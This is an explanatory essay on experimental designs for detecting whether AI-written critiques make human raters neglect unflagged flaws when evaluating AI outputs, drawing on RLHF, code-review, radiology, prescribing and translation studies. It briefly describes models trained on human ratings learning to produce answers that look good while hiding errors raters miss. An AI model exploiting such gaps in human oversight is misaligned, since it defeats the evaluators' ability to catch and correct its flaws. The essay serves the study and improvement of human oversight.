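# Experimental designs for detecting attention narrowing in critique-assisted evaluation

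## What attention narrowing is and how it would appear in the data

Attention narrowing is a drop in how carefully a person checks the rest of an AI output when an AI model has already listed some of its flaws. AI developers increasingly show such lists to the people who judge their models' work. The lists help people find the listed flaws, but they may also cause attention narrowing, which is easy to overlook because the total number of flaws found can still rise.

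### Why people evaluate AI outputs with a model's help

Developers pay people to evaluate AI models' outputs because much of the models' training depends on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people can usually evaluate an output faster and more easily than they could produce an ideal one, and RLHF relies on this difference. Developers also use human judgments to test and monitor models.

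Training on human ratings is vulnerable to flaws that evaluators fail to notice. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that few people can spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to write answers that look good but contain the kinds of errors they overlook.

One remedy is to train another model to look for flaws and to show its comments to the evaluator. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) justified this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by arguing that it is easier to verify a bug that someone has pointed out than to find one. In the version that McAleese and colleagues built for code, each comment appears next to a quoted piece of the answer, and one answer usually gets several comments. Labelers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues reported about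 50% more flaws with the comments than without them, but that total includes both flaws that the model had named and flaws that it had not.

The most obvious reason an AI critique might make evaluators search less is that close reading is tiring, and someone who believes a competent model has already checked the text may sensibly read it less closely. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) draws on earlier research to describe over-reliance on AI advice as often a rational trade-off. Comments also direct attention to particular passages, and an evaluator who has checked six comments has read six passages closely and may feel that the job is done. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, a 2026 paper on AI critiques of scientific manuscripts, raises the related worry that a detailed critique shapes human judgment through the issues it chooses and how it presents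 them. A similar effect is known in radiology as satisfaction of search, where finding one abnormality makes readers more likely to miss another.

Some observed behaviour is consistent with attention narrowing. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a critique pre-filled by a model, the contractors commonly kept or deleted its comments and more rarely added their own. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), developers who started from an automated review mostly stayed with the lines it commented on. Neither pattern is strong evidence by itself, since a person who adds nothing may have searched hard and found nothing else.

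### The terms

Suppose a model writes a short program that contains five mistakes. Each mistake is a *defect*, a real flaw in the output, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The list of all five is the *ground truth*, which an experimenter uses to measure how well people did. The *critic* is the AI model that comments on flaws in an output, and the *critique* is its set of comments on this program. The *rater* is the human who evaluates the program, with or without the critique.

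If the critique points out three of the five defects, those three are *flagged* and the other two are *unflagged*. The critique's *coverage*, the share of the defects it flags, is 60%. *Recall* is the share of a given set of defects that raters report. A rater who reports two of the three flagged defects and one of the two unflagged ones has a recall of 67% on flagged defects, 50% on unflagged defects and 60% overall.

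A *natural defect* is one that the model or person introduced when producing the output. A *planted defect* is one that somebody inserted on purpose, so the experimenter knows where it is. An experimenter can also change which defects the critique covers. *Comment-level withholding* means deleting one randomly chosen correct comment from a critique before the rater sees it, so that the defect it pointed out is unflagged for that rater.

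*Attention narrowing* is a drop in scrutiny of unflagged content caused by showing the critique. Experimenters can't measure scrutiny directly, so they count reports and use a difference in recall as the working measure.

### The narrowing effect

The *narrowing effect* is recall on unflagged defects with the critique shown, minus recall on the same defects with no critique. Write U for the set of defects that the critique leaves out and R for recall:

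narrowing effect = R(U, critique shown) − R(U, no critique)

Attention narrowing would produce a negative value. Zero means that the critique did not change recall on the other defects. The value could also be positive, for instance if a comment about one careless calculation prompts the rater to check the others.

Because of the word "same" in the definition, the experimenter needs a critique for every output, including those that some raters will judge unaided, and must hide the critiques from those raters. Without a critique, the experimenter can't tell which defects count as unflagged in the unaided group.

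Suppose a critic flags 60 of 100 defects, and raters working without the critique find 30 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. With attention narrowing, raters who see the critique would confirm nearly all of the 60 but find fewer than 20 of the other 40.

| Defects | Number | Found without critique | Found with critique | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 (50%) | 54 (90%) | +40 points |
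| Unflagged | 40 | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 66 (66%) | +16 points |

The narrowing effect is −20 percentage points. A study that reported only the bottom row would show a gain of 16 points and miss this harm.

The arithmetic behind the bottom row explains why totals are such a poor instrument here. The change in total recall is an average of the two changes above it, weighted by coverage:

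change in total recall = coverage × change on flagged defects + (1 − coverage) × narrowing effect

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20, or 24 − 8, which gives the 16 points. At this level of coverage, total recall would have risen even if the raters had stopped searching on their own. They would have found none of the 40 unflagged defects but still reported 54 defects in total, compared with 50 for unassisted raters. If they had kept searching as well as they did unaided, they would have found 54 + 20, or 74. Narrowing therefore made them miss eight more defects, and this loss is visible only in the middle row.

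Coverage also determines whether the critique helps overall. If the rates stay at 90% and 30% but the critic flags only 30 of the 100 defects, assisted raters find 27 flagged and 21 unflagged defects. That total of 48 is lower than what they would have found alone. The gain on flagged defects and the loss on unflagged ones cancel when coverage is one third. In a real study they can come close to cancelling, and the result then looks like no effect. Reviewers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues reported a median of 50% of the planted issues whether or not they had an automated review, although that review already named 42% of the issues on average.

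A result of 66 is better than 50 for someone who wants the longest list of defects from a single evaluation. But the unflagged defects are the ones the critic missed, so the human is the only remaining check on them. If the ratings go into training, answers with such defects will consistently earn better scores than they should, because the same critic tends to miss the same kinds of defect. McAleese and colleagues raise this risk, noting that critics can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings may make RLHF work less well.

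### Other reasons why a rater might miss an unflagged defect

A rater might miss a defect for at least four reasons other than attention narrowing, and testing each one requires a separate comparison.

- The defect was harder to find. The comparison that separates this from narrowing is recall on the very same defects among raters who saw no critique.
- The rater ran out of time. To test this, an experimenter can run both conditions, critique and no critique, under a tight limit and again with ample time, and see whether the drop in recall disappears when time is ample.
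- The rater saw the defect but thought that enough had already gone into the report. Here the experimenter asks raters in both conditions to name everything they noticed, separately from what they choose to report, and compares the two lists.
- The rater changed how much evidence to require before reporting anything. The test is to collect confidence scores on both defective and sound passages, with and without the critique, and to compare how well the scores tell the two kinds of passage apart.

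The formula already accounts for the difference in difficulty if it is used as written. Comparing flagged with unflagged defects among assisted raters only would overstate the narrowing. In the example, this comparison gives 90% against 30%, a gap of 60 points, which is three times the actual fall. The overstatement is larger if the critic mostly catches easy defects. Suppose unassisted raters would have found 36 of the 60 flagged defects and 14 of the 40 unflagged ones, again 50 in all. With the same assisted results, the gap is still 60 points, but the narrowing effect is only −5 points (from 35% to 30%).

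Researchers studying visual search have made a subtler version of this mistake. To test whether finding one target makes people miss a second, they usually keep only the trials in which people found the other target first, which excludes trials in which the target of interest was quick to find. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) illustrates the resulting bias with a worked example in which there is no real effect, yet detection of that target appears to drop from 65% to 59%. When Becker and colleagues corrected for the bias, modest effects in two of their own data sets were no longer significant, while a larger effect in a published data set remained significant.

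The other explanations are harder to rule out, because each can push the narrowing effect below zero even when raters search as carefully as ever. The most ordinary one is lack of time. Raters have to read the comments, understand them and check them against the output, which under a fixed deadline leaves less time to look for other flaws. The critique still causes the lost recall in that case, but a longer deadline would fix it without any change in how raters search.

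Separating what raters notice from what they report requires more work from them, but radiologists have done it. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers read 58 chest radiographs twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. The observers described aloud every suspicious feature they considered and separately listed the abnormalities they would put in a report. A code reviewer could do the same, but asking people to mention everything may make them search more thoroughly than they normally would.

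The standard of evidence is how sure the rater must be about an item before reporting it, however many items are already on the list. A change in this standard is therefore different from a feeling that the report is long enough, and it can happen without a change in the ability to detect items. Berbaum and Krupinski found this pattern in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. The added nodules did not change how accurately readers detected other abnormalities (P = .93) or how long they inspected the images, but they made readers more reluctant to report those abnormalities (P < .001).

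A rater who makes fewer false reports may be applying a stricter standard, or may have skipped part of the document and so had fewer chances to object wrongly. Berbaum and Caldwell faced this ambiguity in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, where they gave readers computer prompts that were always correct. Readers seemed to apply stricter standards for reporting other abnormalities than in earlier studies without prompts, and Berbaum and Caldwell suggested that this might indicate less searching. Asking raters for confidence scores on preselected passages avoids part of the problem, because every rater has to look at every passage. But it also prevents skipping, which may be how narrowing causes most missed problems, so an experimenter would want to collect these scores from only some raters, or after the ordinary evaluation.

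Looking less is one reason people miss things, but apparently not the only one, so evidence of where people look can't show by itself whether their attention narrowed. Berbaum, in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, reported that readers gazed at the abnormalities they missed for about as long with an added nodule (7.80 seconds) as without one (7.45 seconds). But Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found that people who stopped searching sooner after finding one item missed more of the remaining items.

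### Accepting a false comment is a different error

Critics also report flaws that do not exist, and a rater may believe them. Narrowing is a different error because it concerns defects the critique leaves out. A rater can make either error without the other, for example by accepting an invented bug but still searching the rest of the program thoroughly. Experiments therefore need to count accepted false comments separately from missed defects that the critique did not flag.

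Studies of over-reliance often measure only whether people accept wrong advice. Jain and colleagues asked raters whether single sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate, and defined over-reliance as doing worse than unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI assistant had misjudged. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not (64.0% correct, against 61.5% unaided). The narrowing formula also compares assisted with unassisted raters on identical items. But each item in this study was one sentence with one verdict, so raters had no list of further defects to neglect.

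Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted both errors in one experiment. In it, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated hospital system, with one genuine prescribing error in each scenario. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without an alert system and in 77.8% with an alert system that did not flag it. In the terms used here, recall on an unflagged defect fell from 50.9% to 22.2%, a narrowing effect of −28.7 points. Students also withheld a safe drug after a false alert in 64.3% of the scenarios that had one.

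The same experiment shows how the two errors can be hard to separate. Every scenario with a silent system also contained a false alert about another drug. Some of the 28.7 points may therefore come from the time students spent on that alert, or from a belief that they had dealt with the only problem in the case. An experiment on critiques would have the same problem if the critiques contained invented flaws. To isolate narrowing, the experiment needs to give at least some raters a critique that omits a known defect but whose comments are all correct.

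## Finding out which defects are really there

A recall figure is only as reliable as the ground truth behind it, which can list things that are not defects or leave out real ones.

If raters never report false entries, those entries lower measured recall by the same proportion in every group. In the earlier example, recall on unflagged defects fell from 50% to 30%, a narrowing effect of −20 points. If one in five entries were false, measured recall would fall from 40% to 24%, an effect of −16 points.

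Missing entries are more dangerous because their effect depends on why they are missing. Random omissions only leave the experimenter with less data, but if the list omits the defects that people overlook when they have a critique, the results will not show the narrowing.

### Planting defects

The surest way to know that a defect is present is to insert it. In a 2024 study of critics built from GPT-4, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also had access to a critic and had to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three sampled critiques. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to find. They gave the contractors an updated critic twice during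 the project.

The rule is convenient for research on narrowing because whenever the critic misses a bug in one sample out of three, the experimenter already has a genuine critique that omits a known defect. The team also trained models to tell altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, so the edits probably left no obvious traces that raters could use as a shortcut.

McAleese and colleagues compared these inserted bugs with natural ones, which came from answers in ordinary ChatGPT training data that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but they did not resemble the mistakes that models usually make. The natural bugs were real model mistakes, but they were easier to catch than average, almost by construction, because a person had already caught each of them. Neither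 set is a fair sample of the defects that matter most here, which are the natural ones that people miss.

The difference between the sets also affected the critics. Most of the training data for CriticGPT, the team's own critic, contained inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer in that data. Measuring that version's coverage on inserted bugs would therefore overstate its coverage of natural ones.

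Whether planted defects are harder or easier to find than natural ones seems to depend on how people plant them. Since the early 1970s, software engineers have planted defects in programs and used the share that testers find to estimate how many natural defects remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that critics of this method argued that planted defects were much easier to find. OpenAI's contractors, who had to plant bugs that a critic would miss, produced harder ones. A study that plants defects should therefore measure how often unaided raters find them, and compare that with how often they find natural defects in the same kind of document.

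Language models can also plant defects. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had a model rewrite passages in 74 scientific papers to introduce errors such as a flipped sign, a false claim or a circular argument. A program discarded edits that changed nothing or broke the formatting, and a different model removed those that looked like typos or were not really errors. The researchers then checked 40 of the surviving edits by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous, so between 5% and 17.5% of that sample may not be real errors.

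A model that plants errors may favour the kinds that other models notice. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility about their own benchmark, and warn that AI reviewers may do better on it than on the errors that human experts care about. In a study of critiques, this bias would make the critic's coverage look higher than it is.

A document with planted defects already had other flaws. The contractors at OpenAI occasionally rated a model's critique as more comprehensive than their own list of the bugs they had inserted. A list of planted defects is therefore enough to measure recall on those defects, but not to measure total recall or count false alarms. If a rater reports something that matches no planted defect, it may be an invention or a natural defect that nobody had recorded.

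### Misleading answers and executable tests

A person can write a deliberately misleading answer from scratch, rather than alter an existing one, and record what is wrong with it, as people did for the "intended critiques" in the study by Saunders and colleagues. Its flaws can run through the entire argument, which is difficult to achieve by changing one line. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines of a program and that they did not investigate such bugs.

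The record covers only the flaws the writer intended, though. People who write misleading summaries also make ordinary mistakes, which they don't record. The intended flaws are ones that a person thought of and expected other people to miss, so they may be a poor guide to a model's mistakes. A model can confidently get a detail wrong that a person trying to mislead wouldn't bother to invent.

For programs, an experimenter can rely less on human judgment by running tests. McAleese and colleagues tried this with problems from programming competitions. They sampled solutions from a model until they had pairs in which one passed the test suite and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques did not significantly help them, apparently because the critics could not find the bugs in such difficult solutions either.

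The researchers could use the test suite to identify the correct solution, but not to list the defects. A program with one defect and a program with five can fail the same test. A single defect can also make twenty tests fail, or stop the program before it reaches the next defect. To measure recall, somebody has to trace the failures to their causes, for example by repairing one defect at a time and rerunning the tests. Tests also miss whatever their author didn't think to check, and a badly written test can reject a correct program.

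Tests are still valuable in a study of narrowing because their results do not depend on what any rater noticed. They work best for confirming a suspected defect. If a test fails on the original program and passes once someone corrects the suspected line, that is strong evidence that the defect was real.

### Collecting natural defects from several raters

Most natural defects have no test that reveals them and no author who remembers introducing them, so someone has to find them by reading, and one reader is not enough. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents.

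OpenAI's raters also missed defects. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem. But even the 6% means that one rater finding no defects in an answer does not establish that it has none.

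The most detailed evidence on what a first pass misses comes from translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark every error in translated news articles, with three translators annotating each document. The translators then did a second pass over finished annotations, in which they could delete, change or add error marks. One of the three revised their own annotations, the other two revised each other's, and two of the three also revised error lists made by automatic systems. None of them were told where the earlier annotations came from.

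| Who made the earlier annotation | Errors added, Chinese–English | Errors added, English–German | Errors deleted, Chinese–English | Errors deleted, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 30.1% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Another translator | 59.2% | 54.6% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| An automatic system | 173.8% | 202.1% | 28.7% | 24.9% |

All figures are percentages of the number of errors in the earlier annotation. Even translators who reread their own annotations marked about a third as many new errors as they had marked the first time, and they deleted far fewer than they added. Riley and colleagues conclude that a second pass helps mainly by finding errors that the first pass missed.

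The figures for automatic systems are so high partly because these systems marked few errors. Translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many. For every 100 errors on an automatic list, an unaided translator would mark about 270, and a translator who started from the automatic list would have, after deletions and additions, roughly 245 in Chinese–English and 277 in English–German. So translators who started from an automatic list ended up with about as many errors as those working from scratch, whereas those who revised a colleague's list made it about a third longer. This calculation is rough because the percentages are averages over individual translators, but it suggests that an experimenter who wants a long list should have people extend a human list, not an automatic one.

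A longer list of errors isn't necessarily better, since some of the additions may be wrong. Riley and colleagues had no ground truth to check against, so they measured how well annotations by separate groups of translators agreed on which characters contained errors. Agreement between single annotations ranged from 0.31 to 0.35, where 1 is full agreement. It rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 when translators had revised both annotations. The second pass helped, but the professional translators still disagreed substantially.

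The size of the list also depends on who contributes to it. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, gave 16 screenshots of a hospital app to four experienced usability inspectors and two AI models. One researcher sorted all the reports into defects, duplicates and false positives. Two others reviewed his decisions, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The inspectors found 72 distinct defects, and the models added 55 that no inspector had reported. The inspectors' combined recall was therefore 57% against the joint list of 127, though it would have been 100% against their own list.

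### How far experts agree on what counts as a defect

After the reports are pooled, someone has to decide which ones describe real defects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually large sample of such decisions. In that study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers, and a second scientist independently judged 908 of them. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases. When they went on to rate its significance on a three-level scale, they agreed in only 59.9% of cases.

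The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the scientists accepted most criticisms and so would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same.

A reliable ground truth depends on experts rejecting the same criticisms, and they seem to agree poorly on which ones to reject. If both scientists rejected criticisms at about the same rate, the published figures imply that about 18% of the criticisms were rejected by at least one of them, but only about 4% by both. Most rejections would therefore depend on which scientist the experimenter asked.

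Counting only significant defects creates a bigger problem, since two experts would assign different levels of significance to about 40% of the criticisms. It seems safer to keep every report that adjudicators accept as correct and to publish the results with and without the disputed ones. Readers can then see whether the narrowing effect appears only under one adjudicator's list.

Experts agree more readily about a criticism they are shown than about what to criticize. Kim and colleagues found that only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. People who only check a list of criticisms may therefore approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not show what the list is missing.

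Some adjudicators also approve errors that aren't real. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false errors to some of the earlier annotations, on words that none of the three original translators had marked. On average, translators kept 12.8% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. An experimenter could mix similar decoys into the pool and replace any adjudicator who accepts too many.

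### When the ground truth depends on the critique

A more serious problem arises when the critique under study has influenced the list of defects. In the extreme case, the ground truth consists only of the critic's own correct comments. The list then contains no unflagged defects, so no experiment can find any narrowing.

A second AI model can extend the list, but it will tend to miss many of the defects that the critic missed, because AI reviewers often make the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, with 4.2 criticisms on average against 8.8, so any two criticisms were more likely to match. Allowing for length, each AI criticism had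 roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's. Combining models did help in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the best model with their strongest review system found 71.6% of the planted errors and six models together found 83.3%.

Raters who have seen the critique can distort the list in a less obvious way, by missing more of the defects it didn't flag. In the earlier example, they found 90% of the 60 flagged defects and 30% of the 40 unflagged ones. Two such raters, working independently, would together find about 59 of the 60 flagged defects but only about 20 of the other 40. The critic's coverage would appear to be 74% on their combined list, when it is really 60%.

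The measured narrowing effect depends on whether the experimenter measures the recall of the same people who build the list. The table assumes that two raters build each list, and that every rater has the same chance of finding each unflagged defect, 30% with the critique and 50% without it.

| Who built the list | Unflagged defects on the list | Recall with critique | Recall without critique | Apparent narrowing effect |
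|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all defects are known | 40 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| The tested raters who saw the critique | 20.4 | 59% | 50% | +9 points |
| The tested raters who worked unaided | 30 | 30% | 67% | −37 points |
| Two other raters who worked unaided | 30 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

When the assisted raters build the list of real defects, harmful narrowing looks like an improvement, because the list includes everything they found and omits much of what they missed. The same bias favors the unaided raters when they build the list, and it makes the effect of narrowing look almost twice as large as it is.

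Separate people should build the list of defects without seeing any critique. If the budget does not allow this, the experimenter can score each rater against defects that other, unaided raters found. Adjudicators should not know which reports came from the critic or from assisted raters, because they might treat a flagged defect as already confirmed.

In the table, even a list from separate, unaided raters gives exactly the right answer only because the example treats all unflagged defects as equally easy to find. In practice, two raters will mostly find the obvious ones. Narrowing could be stronger or weaker for the defects they miss, and an experiment that uses their list cannot show which.

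### Estimating how many defects everybody missed

Capture-recapture can estimate how many defects everybody missed, although no one can list them. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. In software inspection, inspectors act as the traps and defects as the animals. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to this field to 1992.

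Suppose rater A finds 20 defects, rater B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20 defects, so B's recall appears to be 50%. If B's 15 defects are half of all there are, the total is 30. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

which here gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. El-Emam and Laitenberger derive the same result from the number that neither rater found. If the raters work independently, this number should be about equal to the defects only A found, times those only B found, divided by those both found. That is 10 × 5 / 10, or 5. Together the raters found 25 different defects, and 25 + 5 is again 30.

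Suppose instead that both raters saw the same critique. They still find 20 and 15 defects, but 14 of these are the same. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. Since the raters have found 21 different defects between them, the experimenter would conclude that the list is practically complete, even though the document might contain 30. The overlap came from the critique, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few defects remain to be found.

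The formula also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, so its estimate can be inaccurate even when raters work without a critique. If each rater has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious defects and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones, two independent raters will each find about 11 defects and share about 8.3, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then estimates that there are about 15 defects, half the true number.

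Software inspections show the same tendency. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight professionals at NASA had inspected each document. Briand and colleagues combined these inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimated number of defects with the true number. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met their standard for accuracy, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute underestimation to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy.

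Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and an estimator called the jackknife, which uses the number of inspectors who found each defect and allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For studies with only two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger favour a small-sample correction by Chapman, which lowers the estimate in the example only from 30 to 29.5. They chose it after simulating 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, but they judged each estimator mainly by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. An estimate can be 20% too low and still lead to the right decision, so their results support the correction less strongly when the experimenter needs the actual number of defects.

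The estimate can also be too high if raters look for different kinds of defect, because they then overlap less than independent raters would. This may have happened in the usability study by Campos and colleagues. The two AI models together found 89 defects, including 33 of the 72 that the inspectors found. The formula gives 72 × 89 / 33, or about 194 defects, so about 67 would be missing from the joint list of 127. But people and models tended to notice different things in the screenshots, which would raise the estimate, while differences in how hard defects are to find would lower it. It is not clear which error is larger.

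The most useful estimate for a study of narrowing comes from unaided raters and covers only unflagged defects. It does not identify the missing defects, so the experimenter still can't check whether assisted or unaided raters are better at finding them. But if an estimated third of the unflagged defects are missing from the list, the experimenter should recruit more readers before comparing the groups.

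## Experiments that plant a defect the critique leaves out

An experimenter can test for narrowing without a complete list of defects by planting one defect, leaving it out of the critique, and comparing how often raters find it with and without that critique.

### Setting up the experiment

For example, an experiment could use a program that calculates delivery charges and should give free delivery on orders of £50 or more.

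1. Several readers list the program's existing defects without seeing a critique.
2. The experimenter inserts one more defect and keeps a copy of the original. For example, "£50 or more" becomes "more than £50", so a customer who spends exactly £50 has to pay for delivery.
3. The experimenter produces a critique that is accurate but does not mention this defect.
4. Someone else checks that no comment hints at it.
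5. Raters review the damaged program, and a random draw decides which of them see the critique. Both groups get the same instructions and the same amount of time.
6. The experimenter counts how many raters in each group report the planted defect.

If 50 of 100 unaided raters report the planted defect, but only 35 of 100 raters with the critique do, the narrowing effect is −15 percentage points.

The experimenter can produce the critique in three ways. The first is to run the critic on the damaged program repeatedly and keep a critique that misses the defect. That critique is genuine, but the method only works for defects that the critic sometimes misses. The second is to delete the comment that names the defect. This works for any defect, though the critic may rarely produce such a critique by itself. The third and simplest is to run the critic on the original program and insert the defect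 afterwards, but the edit can make an existing comment wrong or change a line that a comment quotes. In every case someone has to check the comments and remove false ones.

Experimenters can easily overlook hints about the planted defect in a critique. Suppose a comment correctly says that a bulk discount fails at exactly ten items. It does not mention delivery, but it would lead many raters to check the program's other thresholds, including the planted one. To test for this, the experimenter could give the critique and a list of possible defects to people who have not seen the program. If they pick the planted defect more often than chance, the critique hints at it.

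It also helps to give a third group a critique that names the planted defect. If many of these raters still don't report it, they may not understand it or may not consider it a defect. Lyell and colleagues included such a condition in their prescribing experiment. Medical students missed only 8.3% of the prescribing errors when an alert named them, compared with about half without alerts, so they could evidently recognise nearly all of the errors once alerted to them.

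### The same defect in both groups

Both groups need to see the same defect, because planted defects vary so much in how hard they are to find. But one rater can't judge the same program twice, since anyone who finds the defect the first time will remember it.

The solution is to give each rater several programs, some with a critique and some without, and to vary which programs have one from rater to rater. Each defect then appears both with and without a critique, but no rater sees it twice. Lyell and colleagues did this with nine prescribing scenarios, which they randomly assigned to conditions for each student. They also randomised the order so that fatigue and practice would not favour one condition.

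### How subtle the defect is and where it sits

A critique can only reduce recall on defects that raters would sometimes have found. Suppose careful readers find an obvious defect 95% of the time, a moderately subtle one 50% of the time and a very subtle one 5% of the time, while skimmers find them 90%, 20% and 2% of the time. If all unaided raters read carefully and the critique turns half of them into skimmers, narrowing lowers recall by 2.5 percentage points on the obvious defect, 15 on the moderately subtle one and 1.5 on the very subtle one. The change in behaviour is the same in all three cases, but an experiment that used only the obvious defect or only the very subtle one would probably miss it.

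The distance between the defect and the flagged text also matters, because a comment may make raters read the surrounding lines more closely and the rest of the program less closely. If recall rises by 10 points near the comments and falls by 10 points elsewhere, the average effect will be zero in a study that plants half its defects in each place.

An experimenter can vary the distance between the comments and the defect, without changing the defect, by choosing which of the critic's correct comments to show. Some raters would see three comments on the function that calculates delivery, and others would see three comments on unrelated functions. Distance in meaning can matter too. The comment about the bulk discount may be a hundred lines from the delivery bug but close to it in meaning, because both concern a threshold.

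### Unmarked errors in translations

The closest published experiment to this design comes from machine translation, where researchers pay people to mark the errors in a translation and then score it. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a GPT-4-based system highlight suspected errors before 21 hired professional translators, all native German speakers, judged English–German translations. The translators could delete, move or add highlights, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Highlights are a simpler form of critique because they contain no explanation, but like written critiques, they flag some parts of the text and leave the rest unflagged.

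Zouhar and colleagues included 12 attention checks among every 100 segments, which averaged 18 words. In each check, they replaced part of the translation with random words, and the AI's highlights did not mark the damage. One example reads "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Each translator also judged the undamaged version of the same segment elsewhere in the shuffled batch.

Zouhar and colleagues compared these results with those of raters who saw no AI highlights. Unaided raters marked the damage in 56% of cases and raters with highlights in 71%, a narrowing effect of +15 points. The scores moved the other way, with unaided raters scoring the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases and raters with highlights in 76%. Raters marked more errors in the damaged version in 54% of cases without highlights and 61% with them. Zouhar and colleagues averaged the three measures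 to get overall pass rates of 65% without highlights and 69% with them, and concluded that automation bias was low.

Averaging the two measures hides their disagreement, and neither marks nor scores show exactly what raters noticed. Unaided raters could respond to the damage by lowering the score without marking anything. They marked only 0.45 errors per segment, while segments that began with AI highlights ended up with 1.63. People who are already editing highlights may be readier to add one. The highlights also lowered the scores of the undamaged versions, which averaged 75.8 with highlights and 79.5 without. The damaged versions averaged 52.6 in both groups, so the smaller gap between versions with highlights doesn't mean that raters judged the damage less harshly.

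A bigger problem is that Zouhar and colleagues did not randomise people between the two groups. Their results for unaided raters are identical to those in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which reports earlier ratings by other people. Judging by the number of errors they marked, the unaided raters were eight bilingual annotators, not the professional translators who later worked with the AI.

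Groups of raters can differ greatly even without AI. Kocmi and colleagues also gave the same unaided task to ten translators from another vendor, who marked 1.00 errors per segment, more than twice as many as the eight bilingual annotators. Another ten people, experienced in a more detailed annotation scheme called MQM, also worked unaided. They had to classify each error by type and saw the same inserted errors as the bilingual annotators.

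| Raters | AI highlights | Marked the inserted error | Scored the damaged version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual annotators | No | 56% | 86% |
| MQM annotators | No | 76% | 78% |
| Professional translators | Yes | 71% | 76% |

The AI's apparent effect on marking is +15 points compared with the bilingual annotators and −5 points compared with the MQM annotators. The MQM group is not a fair comparison either, since its task was different and its scores came from a formula applied to the marked errors. It is also unclear whether the translators with AI highlights saw exactly the same inserted errors. Because the sign of the effect depends on the comparison group, the result cannot establish that highlights help people notice unmarked errors, or that they do no harm.

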